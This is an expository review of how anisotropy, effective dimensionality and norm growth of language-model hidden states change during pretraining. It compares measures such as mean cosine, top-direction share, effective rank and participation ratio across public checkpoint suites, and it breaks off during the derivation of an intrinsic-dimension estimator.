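# Anisotropy, effective dimensionality and norm growth of hidden representations during language model pretraining

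## What is being measured, and why follow it during pretraining?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Pretraining is the long first stage in which the network learns to do this from a very large body of writing, before any tuning for conversation or instructions. Between input and output, the model turns each piece of text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and revises it many times. Researchers can collect these vectors from a few thousand texts and measure how similar their directions are, how many of the available dimensions they use, and how long they are. All three properties change during pretraining, though they don't always rise or fall steadily. Some researchers suspect that these changes mark stages in what a model learns, while others suspect that they mostly reflect how engineers set up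 the training run.

### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the usual design. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block computes, for each token, a weighted sum over information from that token and the ones before it, and the feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

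$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{FeedForward}(x)$$

The running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Pythia 1B, one of the models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released with *Pythia* (2023), has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, so a single token leaves behind 16 hidden states of that size. (Pythia computes the two blocks side by side instead of one after the other, but the sum works the same way.)

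Repeated addition can make a vector very long, so transformers include a normalisation step. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. A popular variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In the usual design, this happens just before each block, on a copy of the residual stream. Ignoring the learned scale and offset, every vector of 2,048 numbers reaches the block with length √2,048, or about 45, whatever its length in the stream, so the block receives the vector's direction but not its original length.

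OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) report moving the normalisation to the output of each block to make training more stable. Each block takes in the residual stream without normalising it first, and the normalisation controls the size of what the block adds. Growth in OLMo 2's hidden states therefore does not mean quite the same thing as growth in a model of the usual design, which matters when comparing their curves.

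After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the hidden state into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

### The training run

The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and an optimiser moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that batch. Biderman and colleagues trained for 143,000 steps with batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which is about 2.1 million tokens per step and roughly 300 billion in total.

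The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and it follows a schedule. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues raised it from zero to its peak over the first 2,000 steps (the warmup), then lowered it along a cosine curve aimed at a tenth of the peak. A shorter second stage, on a different mix of data, took it down to zero. With weight decay, the optimiser also shrinks the weights by a small fraction at each step, regardless of the data. At Amber's peak learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1, the shrinkage is about 0.003 per cent per step, but it is repeated over hundreds of thousands of steps.

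During pretraining, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, mainly so that they can restart after a crash. Anyone who has these checkpoints can load the model as it was at step 1,000 and at step 100,000, feed both versions the same texts and compare their hidden states.

### From vectors to a spectrum

Suppose a model had hidden states of only two numbers, and four texts produced the states (9, 7), (3, 1), (7, 3) and (5, 5). They are four points on a sheet of paper. Their mean is (6, 4). Subtracting it leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and from these one computes the covariance matrix:

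$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The fives are the variances of the two coordinates. The fours are the covariance between them, which is positive because the coordinates tend to be high or low together, so the cloud is a thin ellipse along the diagonal. The eigenvectors of the matrix are the axes of that ellipse, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them, which are 9 along the diagonal and 1 across it. The covariance spectrum is the list of eigenvalues, largest first. The top-direction share is the fraction of the total variance that lies along the largest axis, which here is 9 out of 10.

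Doubling the length of all four vectors turns the eigenvalues into 36 and 4, and the share stays at 90 per cent, so uniform growth in length does not by itself change the shape of the cloud. If the mean is not subtracted from the original vectors, the eigenvalues are about 60.7 and 1.3 and the share rises to 98 per cent, because the cloud's distance from the origin now counts as spread. Shares computed with and without centring are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and texts.

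Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, pass a sample of web texts through each checkpoint and keep one vector per text, the final-layer hidden state of the last token. They chose this vector because the model's next prediction depends directly on it. For OLMo-2 7B, each vector has 4,096 coordinates, so the spectrum has 4,096 eigenvalues. The more steeply the eigenvalues fall off, the fewer directions carry most of the variance. The various counts of "dimensions in use" are different ways to summarize the eigenvalues in one number.

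The results depend on the choice of vectors as much as on the choice of formula. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) also computes a spectrum at successive checkpoints, but from the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) on 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Both studies include Pythia 1B, but their spectra are not interchangeable because they describe different vectors.

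### Why anyone looks at this

The loss in a healthy run falls quickly and then slowly, with little other visible structure, while abilities appear less evenly. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 91 small tasks at successive checkpoints and recorded when each model first passed a fixed level of accuracy on each task. Copying came first, then simple string operations and picking facts out of a passage, with multi-step arithmetic much later. The order was similar across models (the rank correlation averaged 0.81), but only when the accuracy levels were fixed, not when they were set relative to each model's best score.

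Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that the loss can stay smooth while a model acquires separate skills because averaging many S-shaped drops that happen at different times gives a nearly smooth curve. To recover the drops, they split the change in loss between checkpoints by individual example and by direction in weight space, then grouped examples whose loss fell together. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. Splitting the loss by direction also revealed the skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary curves had not shown.

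That method needs information about the curvature of the loss at each checkpoint, which is laborious to get. Spectra are much easier to compute, since they take only one pass over a sample of text and a standard matrix calculation. They require no labelled answers, and researchers don't have to decide in advance which skill to look for. Li and colleagues report that effective rank, a soft count of the directions in use, goes down, up and down again while the loss falls almost without interruption. If these reversals happened when training moved from one stage to the next, researchers could use them to divide a run into stages with very little computation.

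Some of the abruptness may come from the scoring, though. If a five-token answer counts only when every token is right, a steady rise in per-token accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent lifts the score from 3 to 59 per cent. Two results suggest that scoring is not the full explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that performance on two exam benchmarks starts to improve only below a certain pretraining loss, even under continuous measures such as the probability of the correct choice. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that small addition models differing only in their random seed still fall into separate clusters under a continuous error score, instead of spreading evenly.

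The first of these results, however, weakens the case for measuring geometry. If an ability appears at a particular value of the loss, then the loss, which every training team already logs, is a usable marker, and a geometric statistic has to be a better one.

### The public checkpoints

Almost all of the evidence comes from a few developers who published intermediate checkpoints. Pythia is the most heavily used. Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order, then trained all eight again on a deduplicated copy of the data. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, in *OLMo* (2024), released a 1B and a 7B model with hundreds of checkpoints. Later versions include OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for any token. Liu, Qiao and colleagues, in *LLM360* (2023), released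 Amber, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with a checkpoint for each of 360 equal portions of its data.

BLOOM is older and has far fewer checkpoints. The full model has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 natural languages (*BLOOM*, 2022), but geometric work relies on its smaller versions. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) counts only four to eight valid intermediate checkpoints for each of three sizes. The exact order of BLOOM's training text is uncertain because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, its engineers dealt with failures by rewinding the run and skipping the offending data.

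| Models | Parameters | Training tokens | Earliest public checkpoint | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 300B | step 0, then step 1 (2M tokens) | 154 per model |
| BLOOM, small versions | 560M, 1.1B, 1.7B | 341B | step 1,000 | 6, 8 and 4 |
| Amber | 6.7B | 1.26T | about 3.5B tokens | 360, evenly spaced |
| OLMo 1B-0724 | 1B | 3.05T | step 1,000 (2B tokens) | hundreds across the first OLMo release |
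| OLMoE 1B-7B | 7B, 1B active | 5.1T | step 5,000 (20B tokens) | every 5,000 steps at the start of Xu's sample |
| OLMo-2 7B | 7B | 4.05T | about 1B tokens | thousands across the family |

The figure for OLMo-2 7B's first checkpoint comes from *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). The Allen Institute has since filled part of the early gap for the 1B model. It repeated the beginning of that run from the same initial weights and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, according to its model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. The repeat is not identical to the original because large training runs are not fully deterministic. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 of these checkpoints, up to about 76 billion tokens, and checkpoints from step 0 of the newer Olmo 3 7B.

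### What the spacing allows one to date

Xu warns that the start of a training curve often marks the first published checkpoint rather than an event in training. Published checkpoints start near 2 million tokens for Pythia 1B, at 2 billion for OLMo 1B and at 20 billion for OLMoE. Groeneveld and colleagues put the end of a 5,000-step warmup at about 21 billion tokens. Checkpoints that start at 20 billion would miss nearly all of a warmup that long, and a statistic that fell and recovered during it would look as if it had been rising from the start.

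The spacing of checkpoints also limits how precisely researchers can date a change. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Up to step 2,000, a turning point can be dated only to within a factor of about two, while around step 50,000 neighbouring checkpoints are 2 per cent apart. Researchers often analyse only some of the available checkpoints to save computing time. Xu's sample for OLMo 1B has nothing between 117 billion and 264 billion tokens, so a change in that interval would look the same on the plot whether it took a thousand steps or seventy thousand. BLOOM 1.7B has four checkpoints over 300,000 steps, so the gaps are about a third of the run.

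The choice of axis can also mislead. A change that lasts from 1 to 10 billion tokens takes up 3 per cent of Pythia's run on a linear axis, where it can look like a jump, and nearly a fifth on a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, where it can look like a gentle slope. Comparing models by fraction of training can mislead too, because 20 billion tokens is 7 per cent of Pythia's run but 0.4 per cent of OLMoE's. There is also usually only one run per model. Biderman and colleagues decided against repeating the Pythia runs with different random seeds, estimating that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars, so the suite itself does not show how much a turning point moves by chance.

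Suppose effective rank in some model clearly peaks at 50 billion tokens. The peak should still appear when the layer, text sample or formula changes. Finding its cause takes experiments that change the data, the loss or the optimiser settings one at a time. Li and colleagues note that the initial collapse they observe coincides with the learning-rate warmup. Even a reproducible peak with a known cause could still have no connection to what the model can do. To test for a connection, researchers can check whether an ability or mechanism appears near the peak and shifts when the peak shifts. Two curves that bend at about the same time are weak evidence of a connection, because so much changes in the first few per cent of a pretraining run.

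## What is anisotropy, and why does it grow during training?

A set of vectors is isotropic if the vectors point in all directions about equally, and anisotropic otherwise. A set can be anisotropic in many ways, and the two most common measures detect different ones.

### Mean cosine and top-direction share

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The mean cosine averages it over all pairs among *n* hidden states:

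$$\text{mean cosine} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so an average cosine of 0.2 is already far from isotropy.

With λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the eigenvalues in the covariance spectrum, the top-direction share is

$$\text{top-direction share} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

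An even spread over 2,048 directions would give 0.05 per cent.

Suppose every hidden state is the sum of one shared vector of length 2 and a random vector of length 1. In many dimensions, the random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the shared vector. The dot product of any two hidden states is then about 4 and the squared length of each is about 5, so the mean cosine is about 0.8. Centring subtracts the mean, which removes the shared vector and leaves only the random ones. The mean cosine then falls to about zero, and the top direction's share of the total squared length falls from about 80 per cent to far below one per cent.

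The average cosine can also be near zero when the top-direction share is high. If half the hidden states sit at +3 along some axis and half at −3, again with noise of length 1, pairs on the same side have a cosine of 0.9 and pairs on opposite sides −0.9, so the average is about zero. The axis carries 9 of the 10 units of variance, so the top-direction share is 90 per cent. Centring changes neither measure because the mean is already zero.

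For large *n*, the mean cosine between *n* vectors is almost exactly the squared length of their average after each is scaled to length 1. It therefore measures only how strongly the vectors point in a shared direction. The share of variance along the top direction, computed on centred vectors, measures how unevenly the vectors spread around their average.

Length also matters, because the mean cosine gives every vector the same weight, while a vector's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its length. If 4,095 hidden states have length 1 and one has length 1,000, that one state accounts for over 99 per cent of the variance, whether or not the states are centred.

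### Rogue coordinates

Anisotropy can come from very few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a handful of "rogue dimensions", often just one to three, dominate both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in models such as GPT-2. If 767 of 768 coordinates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and the last always equals 30, that last coordinate alone raises the mean cosine between hidden states from about 0 to 900/1,667, or 0.54. Centring removes a constant coordinate completely. But if the coordinate varies with a standard deviation of 10, it still has 12 per cent of the total variance after centring, about 90 times its even share.

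Rogue coordinates are highly sensitive to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel report a mean cosine above 0.99 between tokens in first position, compared with 0.623 and 0.564 between tokens elsewhere. Including first tokens in a sample can therefore change the measured anisotropy. Li and colleagues exclude them by keeping only the last token of each text.

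### The curves across checkpoints

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, tracked the top-direction share through the pretraining of BLOOM-3B and Pythia-2.8B. They fed each checkpoint text from enwik8, a 100-million-byte extract of English Wikipedia, after removing code and markup. For every layer they grouped the hidden states into batches of at least 4,096, centred them, computed the share in each batch and averaged over batches. In both models the share grew and then levelled off. (Their intrinsic-dimension curves rise and then fall, which is a separate puzzle.)

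In trained models, how anisotropy varies across layers depends on the type of model. In decoders, which process text from left to right and predict the next token, anisotropy is highest in the middle layers, so a plot of it against depth is bell-shaped. Razzhigaev and colleagues found this pattern in OPT, GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama 2 and Falcon. The profile is much flatter in encoders such as BERT, which use the text on both sides of a gap to fill it in.

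A growing shared mean can't explain these curves, because the vectors were centred. Some models tie their weights, which means they use one matrix both to look up the starting vectors and to score the next token. Weight tying can't be necessary for the growth, because the share grows in Pythia-2.8B, which doesn't tie its weights, as well as in BLOOM-3B, which does.

A single token may cause much of the peak in the middle layers. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues trace the peak to massive activations, which make the first token's hidden state hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others in those layers. They saw this develop around step 1,000 in Pythia 410M and 6.9B. They computed the share within single texts and without centring, but the arithmetic above shows that centring would not remove one very large vector.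 It is an open question how much of the growth that Razzhigaev and colleagues measured would remain if first tokens were excluded.

The bell shape also depends on measuring the hidden states. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) instead took activations from the feed-forward blocks of Pythia-410M and summarised them with a smaller set of directions. The last layer was then the concentrated one, with a single component covering 70 per cent of the variance at every stage they sampled, while the middle layer needed more than a hundred components.

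### Rare tokens

The oldest of the three main explanations starts from the fact that a few tokens are very common and most are rare. Jun Gao and colleagues argued in 2019 that training pushes the vectors of rare tokens together. The argument concerns the rows of the unembedding matrix, one row per vocabulary item. The score of token *i* is the dot product of its row *eᵢ* with the final hidden state *h*, and one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the row by

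$$\Delta e_i = \eta\,(\delta_i - p_i)\,h$$

Here *pᵢ* is the model's predicted probability for token *i*, and δᵢ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others. The row of the correct token moves towards *h*, and every other row moves away from *h* in proportion to its token's probability.

A new model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 1 in 50,000. Over a million positions, the row of a token that occurs once gets one unit of pull towards a hidden state and about 20 units of push away. If the hidden states share a component, the pushes add up along it, in the same direction for tens of thousands of rare tokens. A token that makes up 1 per cent of the text gets 10,000 units of pull against the same 20 of push, so its row moves in the opposite direction. The imbalance shrinks once the model has learned roughly how common each token is, because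 the rare token's *pᵢ* then averages about one in a million, and push and pull nearly cancel along the shared component. On this account, most of the drift should happen early in training.

Training can also push hidden states toward a shared direction. Once the embeddings of rare tokens cluster on one side, a hidden state that leans to the opposite side lowers all their scores at once. This usually improves the prediction, because rare tokens are seldom correct. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found a similar effect in many recent models. A few last-layer coordinates take extreme values for most inputs and favour frequent words. The remaining coordinates outweigh them when a rare word is correct.

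Biś, Podkorytov and Liu showed in *Too Much in Common* that the vectors had drifted in a common direction, and that subtracting the mean leaves them close to isotropic. This corrected earlier work, which had described the vectors as squeezed into a narrow cone. The drift matches the first toy example above, with a large shared vector and noise around it. It accounts well for a high mean cosine, but not for the growth that Razzhigaev and colleagues found after centring.

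Bernas and colleagues try to explain how token frequency concentrates variance. They assume that hidden states lie near a smooth curved surface, which is approximately flat within a small neighbourhood. A state at a small distance *t* from the centre of its neighbourhood deviates from the flat approximation by an amount proportional to *t*². The gradient for a linear layer is an error signal multiplied by the layer's input, so weights that act on the flat directions get updates proportional to *t*, and the others get updates proportional to *t*². They argue that frequent tokens stay at small *t* and so mostly strengthen the flat directions, and that later gradients are then even larger along those directions relative to the others.

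Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In Pythia and SmolLM2, the vectors of frequent tokens changed less between checkpoints than those of rare tokens (a correlation of about −0.5 with log-frequency), but EuroBERT, a family of encoders, showed this pattern weakly or not at all. In the first 30 per cent of training, the main directions of early hidden states in OLMo 1B's middle layer got about 59 times as much gradient energy per direction as an equal number of other directions. In the last 30 per cent, they got 22 times as much. But the gradient contains the input as a factor, so directions in which the input varies a lot will get large gradients whether or not there is a curved surface. The comparison is decent evidence for a feedback loop in which directions with large variation get large updates, but much weaker evidence that token frequency starts the loop.

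### The optimiser

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out a gap in the frequency argument. In one step of plain gradient descent, the correct token's row moves by η(1 − *p*)*h*, where *p* is its probability, and the other rows together move by the opposite amount. These changes sum to zero, so the average row stays where it began, although rare tokens can drift one way while frequent tokens drift the other.

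Most language models, however, are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the square root of its second moment, a running average of the squared gradient. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the second moments of the token rows and found them roughly proportional to token frequency. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, its row therefore takes steps about 100 times as large for the same gradient. The many small pushes on rare tokens no longer cancel the pulls on frequent ones, so the average row moves.

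They tested this with a modified optimiser, Coupled Adam, which gives every token row the same second moment, averaged over the vocabulary, and uses ordinary Adam for the rest of the model. The table shows the length of the average row divided by the average length of a row. This ratio is zero when there is no collective drift.

| Model size | Training tokens | Standard Adam | Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
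| 125M | 5B | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 125M | 10B | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 125M | 20B | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 1.3B | 105B | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 2.6B | 210B | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The 125M figures are averages over three random seeds and come from separate runs of different lengths. The drift grew with the amount of training under standard Adam and almost vanished under the modified version. Using plain gradient descent with momentum for the token rows also removed it. Some drift remained in the larger models. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying is the cause, because their calculation covers only the matrix's role in scoring the output, but they did not test this.

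This is the best causal evidence for any of the explanations, because it comes from changing one thing and retraining. But it concerns token vectors, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk did not report the effect on hidden states. Some of the drift must carry over when weights are tied, since the same rows are the first vectors in the residual stream. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*) found that tied matrices resemble the output matrices of untied models more than their input matrices, because the output gradients dominate early in training. The link is weak further up the network. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, 2026) found little correlation across 108 small models between the effective rank of the unembedding matrix and that of the final hidden states.

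### Sharp attention

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, doubted that frequency alone explains anisotropy. They computed the mean cosine in each layer of models that read characters or bytes and so have no long tail of rare words at the input. All of these models had at least one clearly anisotropic layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed to have higher values than the rest. This weakens the frequency account without refuting it, because letters and bytes have skewed frequencies too. The results for speech and images are harder to explain by frequency. Every layer of every speech transformer they tested had a mean cosine of at least 0.2. Most of the image transformers had some anisotropic layers, while most convolutional image networks, which use no attention, did not.

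Godey and colleagues propose instead that training rewards sharp attention, in which a few tokens get nearly all the weight. Each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token, and the softmax of the dot products between queries and keys determines how much each token attends to each other one. Sharp attention therefore needs large differences between those dot products. Godey and colleagues suggest that heads produce these differences by moving all their queries and all their keys along a shared direction.

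The first experiment used a single untrained block with BERT's initial weights. The researchers added the same vector to all of its random inputs and gradually made that vector longer. Attention became sharper, and the outputs always had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity than the inputs. This slight increase could add up over many blocks, though the experiment tested only one. When the shared vector was short, it had little effect on attention, so the experiment does not show how drift would start.

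They then followed real training in MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with public checkpoints. As training went on, the average query and the average key in almost every attention head became aligned, pointing in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last layers. Attention grew sharper over the same period. The alignment began within the first few steps in some heads, and only after 8 per cent of training in at least one.

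Alignment by itself would not sharpen anything, however. Write each query as the average query plus a deviation, *q̄* + *aᵢ*, and each key as *k̄* + *bⱼ*. Their dot product is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \bar q \cdot \bar k + a_i \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot b_j + a_i \cdot b_j$$

For a given query, the first two terms add the same amount to every key's score, so they don't change the softmax output. The average query can still sharpen attention through the third term, but only by favouring the same tokens for every query. This fits attention sinks, where most positions attend to the first token, better than it fits sharp attention in general. Godey and colleagues say that they found a correlation between anisotropy and sharp attention but did not prove that sharp attention needs anisotropy.

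They also report that in some models, including two speech models, the mean cosine does not track the length of the average hidden state from layer to layer, and they infer that drift is not always responsible for anisotropy. But the length of the average also depends on the lengths of the individual hidden states, which change a great deal with depth. Once each vector is scaled to length 1, the mean cosine and the drift are the same quantity.

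### Is it inherent to transformers?

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. They tracked how this develops over training and concluded that these models optimise their final LayerNorm for isotropy, and that anisotropic models do not develop as earlier theories had predicted. The finding is a problem for all three explanations. The large Pythia models learned next-token prediction from ordinary text with its usual skew, using Adam and standard attention, so these conditions do not always make a transformer's output anisotropic.

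Much of the conflict comes from measuring different layers. In a later paper, *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) computed the mean cosine at every layer of GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Gemma. Most layers were anisotropic to some extent at every model size, but the last layer was either nearly isotropic or strongly anisotropic. Among the Pythia models, it was strongly anisotropic only in those with 160 million parameters or fewer. So the large Pythia models can be isotropic at the last layer, which Machina and Mercer measured, and anisotropic in earlier layers. A final LayerNorm could produce this difference, because its learned offset can subtract a shared vector and its learned scale can shrink a rogue coordinate.

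Model size and weight tying account for some of the rest. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer attribute the isotropy to Pythia's untied weights, which fits the idea that tying carries output drift back to the input. But untying can't be enough to prevent anisotropy, since the small Pythia models are also untied and their last-layer mean cosine jumps late in training, at about the point where their loss begins to worsen (saturation). This growth differs from the rise and plateau in BLOOM-3B and Pythia-2.8B in shape, layer and measure.

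Several studies, including that of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, report a third measure. For each principal direction *c* (scaled to length 1), it sums the exponential of *c* · *eᵢ* over all token vectors, then divides the smallest sum by the largest. A score of 1 is meant to indicate isotropy, but a model can also score close to 1 simply because its vectors are short. If every token had the identical vector, of length 0.1, the mean cosine would be 1 and this score would still be about 0.90. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's runs with standard Adam, the score is close to the value calculated from the length of the average vector alone.

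Once these differences are set aside, the two titles conflict less than they seem to. Nearly every text transformer measured so far has anisotropic hidden states in at least some layers. At least one image transformer, MiT, appears to have none, so attention does not always produce them. At the last layer, anisotropy depends on the model's size and how it was trained. The middle layers are less well understood. Razzhigaev and colleagues saw the centred top-direction share grow there, but no one has tested any of the three explanations directly against that measure. A partial test would be to train the same small decoder with standard Adam and with Coupled Adam, then compute the share at each layer with and without first tokens.

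## What do the measures of dimensionality count?

The top-direction share covers only the largest eigenvalue. If that direction holds 70 per cent of the variance, the other 30 per cent could lie along one more direction or along a thousand. Measures of dimensionality use either the whole spectrum of eigenvalues or the distances between neighbouring points. These measures count different things, so their values for the same hidden states can differ by a factor of a hundred.

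### Soft counts of directions

The simplest count is the number of eigenvalues above zero, but noise and rounding error make nearly every eigenvalue of real hidden states slightly positive. One remedy is to count how many directions it takes, starting from the largest, to cover a fixed share of the variance, such as 99 per cent. The soft counts need no such threshold. With *pᵢ* for the share of the variance along direction *i*, they are

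$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The exponent is the entropy of the shares. If *k* directions have equal variance and the others have none, both formulas give *k*. Otherwise the participation ratio is lower, because small shares contribute almost nothing once squared.

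Suppose the variance is split across four directions in shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The squared shares add up to 0.52, so the participation ratio is 1/0.52, or about 1.92. The entropy of the shares is 0.94, so the effective rank is e^0.94, or about 2.56. Covering 99 per cent of the variance takes all four directions.

### Two formulas called RankMe

Many papers call the effective rank RankMe, after a method that Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed for comparing image models without labelled data. The formula goes back to Roy and Vetterli (2007). *RankMe* calculates the shares from the singular values of the data matrix, which has one row per input. For centred data, these are the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, up to a constant factor. Taking square roots makes the shares more equal, which raises the effective rank. In the example, the largest share becomes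 0.47 and the other three become 0.18 each, so the effective rank rises from 2.56 to 3.58.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) also uses singular values. Li and colleagues use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and call the result RankMe too. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are also its singular values, so "singular values" is ambiguous unless a paper names the matrix. Some papers use "participation ratio" for the entropy formula. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal models, reports both versions of effective rank under separate names.

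Centring can matter even more than the choice of formula. In the earlier example, every vector is a shared vector of length 2 plus a random one of length 1. With 2,048 dimensions and unlimited samples, both versions give about 2,048 after centring. Without centring, the eigenvalue version gives about 7.6 and the singular-value version about 1,770. Garrido and colleagues do not centre, while Li and colleagues assume centred vectors. For its covariance version, *LAYERSCOPE* also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which stops a rogue coordinate from dominating through its scale alone.

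### The spectral decay exponent

In many trained networks the eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power of their rank:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

The spectral decay exponent α is the downward slope of the spectrum on a log-log plot. A larger α means fewer directions hold most of the variance. With 2,048 eigenvalues, the effective rank is about 280 when α = 1 and about 5 when α = 2.

Unlike effective rank, the exponent does not grow with the width of the model. If α stays at 1 while the number of coordinates doubles to 4,096, the effective rank rises to about 430. This makes α more convenient for comparing models of different widths, provided the spectrum follows a power law. The spectrum in the four-direction example does not, since a straight line fitted to all four points gives α = 1.43, while a line through the last three gives zero. Garrido and colleagues object that the power-law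 assumption fails when vectors have collapsed onto a few directions. Li and colleagues report such a collapse at the start of pretraining, so the exponent may be least reliable then.

### When the measures disagree

Top-direction share and effective rank can rise together. Suppose a cloud starts with two directions of equal variance, and training turns it into one with 60 per cent of the variance along one direction and 5 per cent along each of eight others. The top-direction share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, which looks like concentration, but effective rank also rises, from 2 to 4.5, because the remaining variance is now spread over eight directions instead of one.

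The participation ratio and the effective rank can move in opposite directions. If the same cloud ends up with 80 per cent of its variance along one direction and 1 per cent along each of twenty others, its participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.56 while its effective rank rises to 3.

| Shares of variance | Top-direction share | Participation ratio | Effective rank (eigenvalues) | Effective rank (singular values) | Directions for 99% |
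|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 3 × 0.1 | 0.70 | 1.92 | 2.56 | 3.58 | 4 |
| 2 × 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.6, 8 × 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.63 | 4.50 | 7.88 | 9 |
| 0.8, 20 × 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 3.00 | 14.7 | 20 |

A turning point in one of these statistics therefore may not appear in another, even when both are computed from the same hidden states. If two papers disagree about whether dimensionality was rising at some training step, it makes sense to compare their formulas first.

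All of these measures weight directions by variance, which is not the same as how much the model relies on them. Li and colleagues removed the ten largest directions from the hidden states of Pythia 1B and tested it on SciQ, a set of science questions with four possible answers. Accuracy hardly changed (0.838 before, 0.849 after). When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 0.225, about chance. The result was similar for OLMo-2 7B. They conclude that one should measure the full spectrum and not just its top. I would add that the models needed the directions with the most weight in every formula above least for this test.

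### Flat and curved

Points spread around a circle have equal variance along two directions, so the participation ratio and both versions of effective rank are 2. Their intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single number, the angle, locates each point. A closed curve that winds through fifty independent planes, with equal variance in each, has a linear dimension of 100 but still has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

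The most common estimator of intrinsic dimension is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, it takes the distance *r₁* to the nearest neighbour and the distance *r₂* to the second nearest. Suppose the points near it spread evenly over *d* dimensions. The volume of a ball then grows as the *d*-th power of its radius, and the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second. The chance that it lies within 1/*x* of that radius is therefore *x*⁻ᵈ. Writing μ for the ratio *r₂*/*r₁*,

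$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\ln \mu > t) = e^{-dt}$$

The second expression describes an exponential distribution, whose mean is 1/*d*. The estimate is one over the average logarithm of the ratio:

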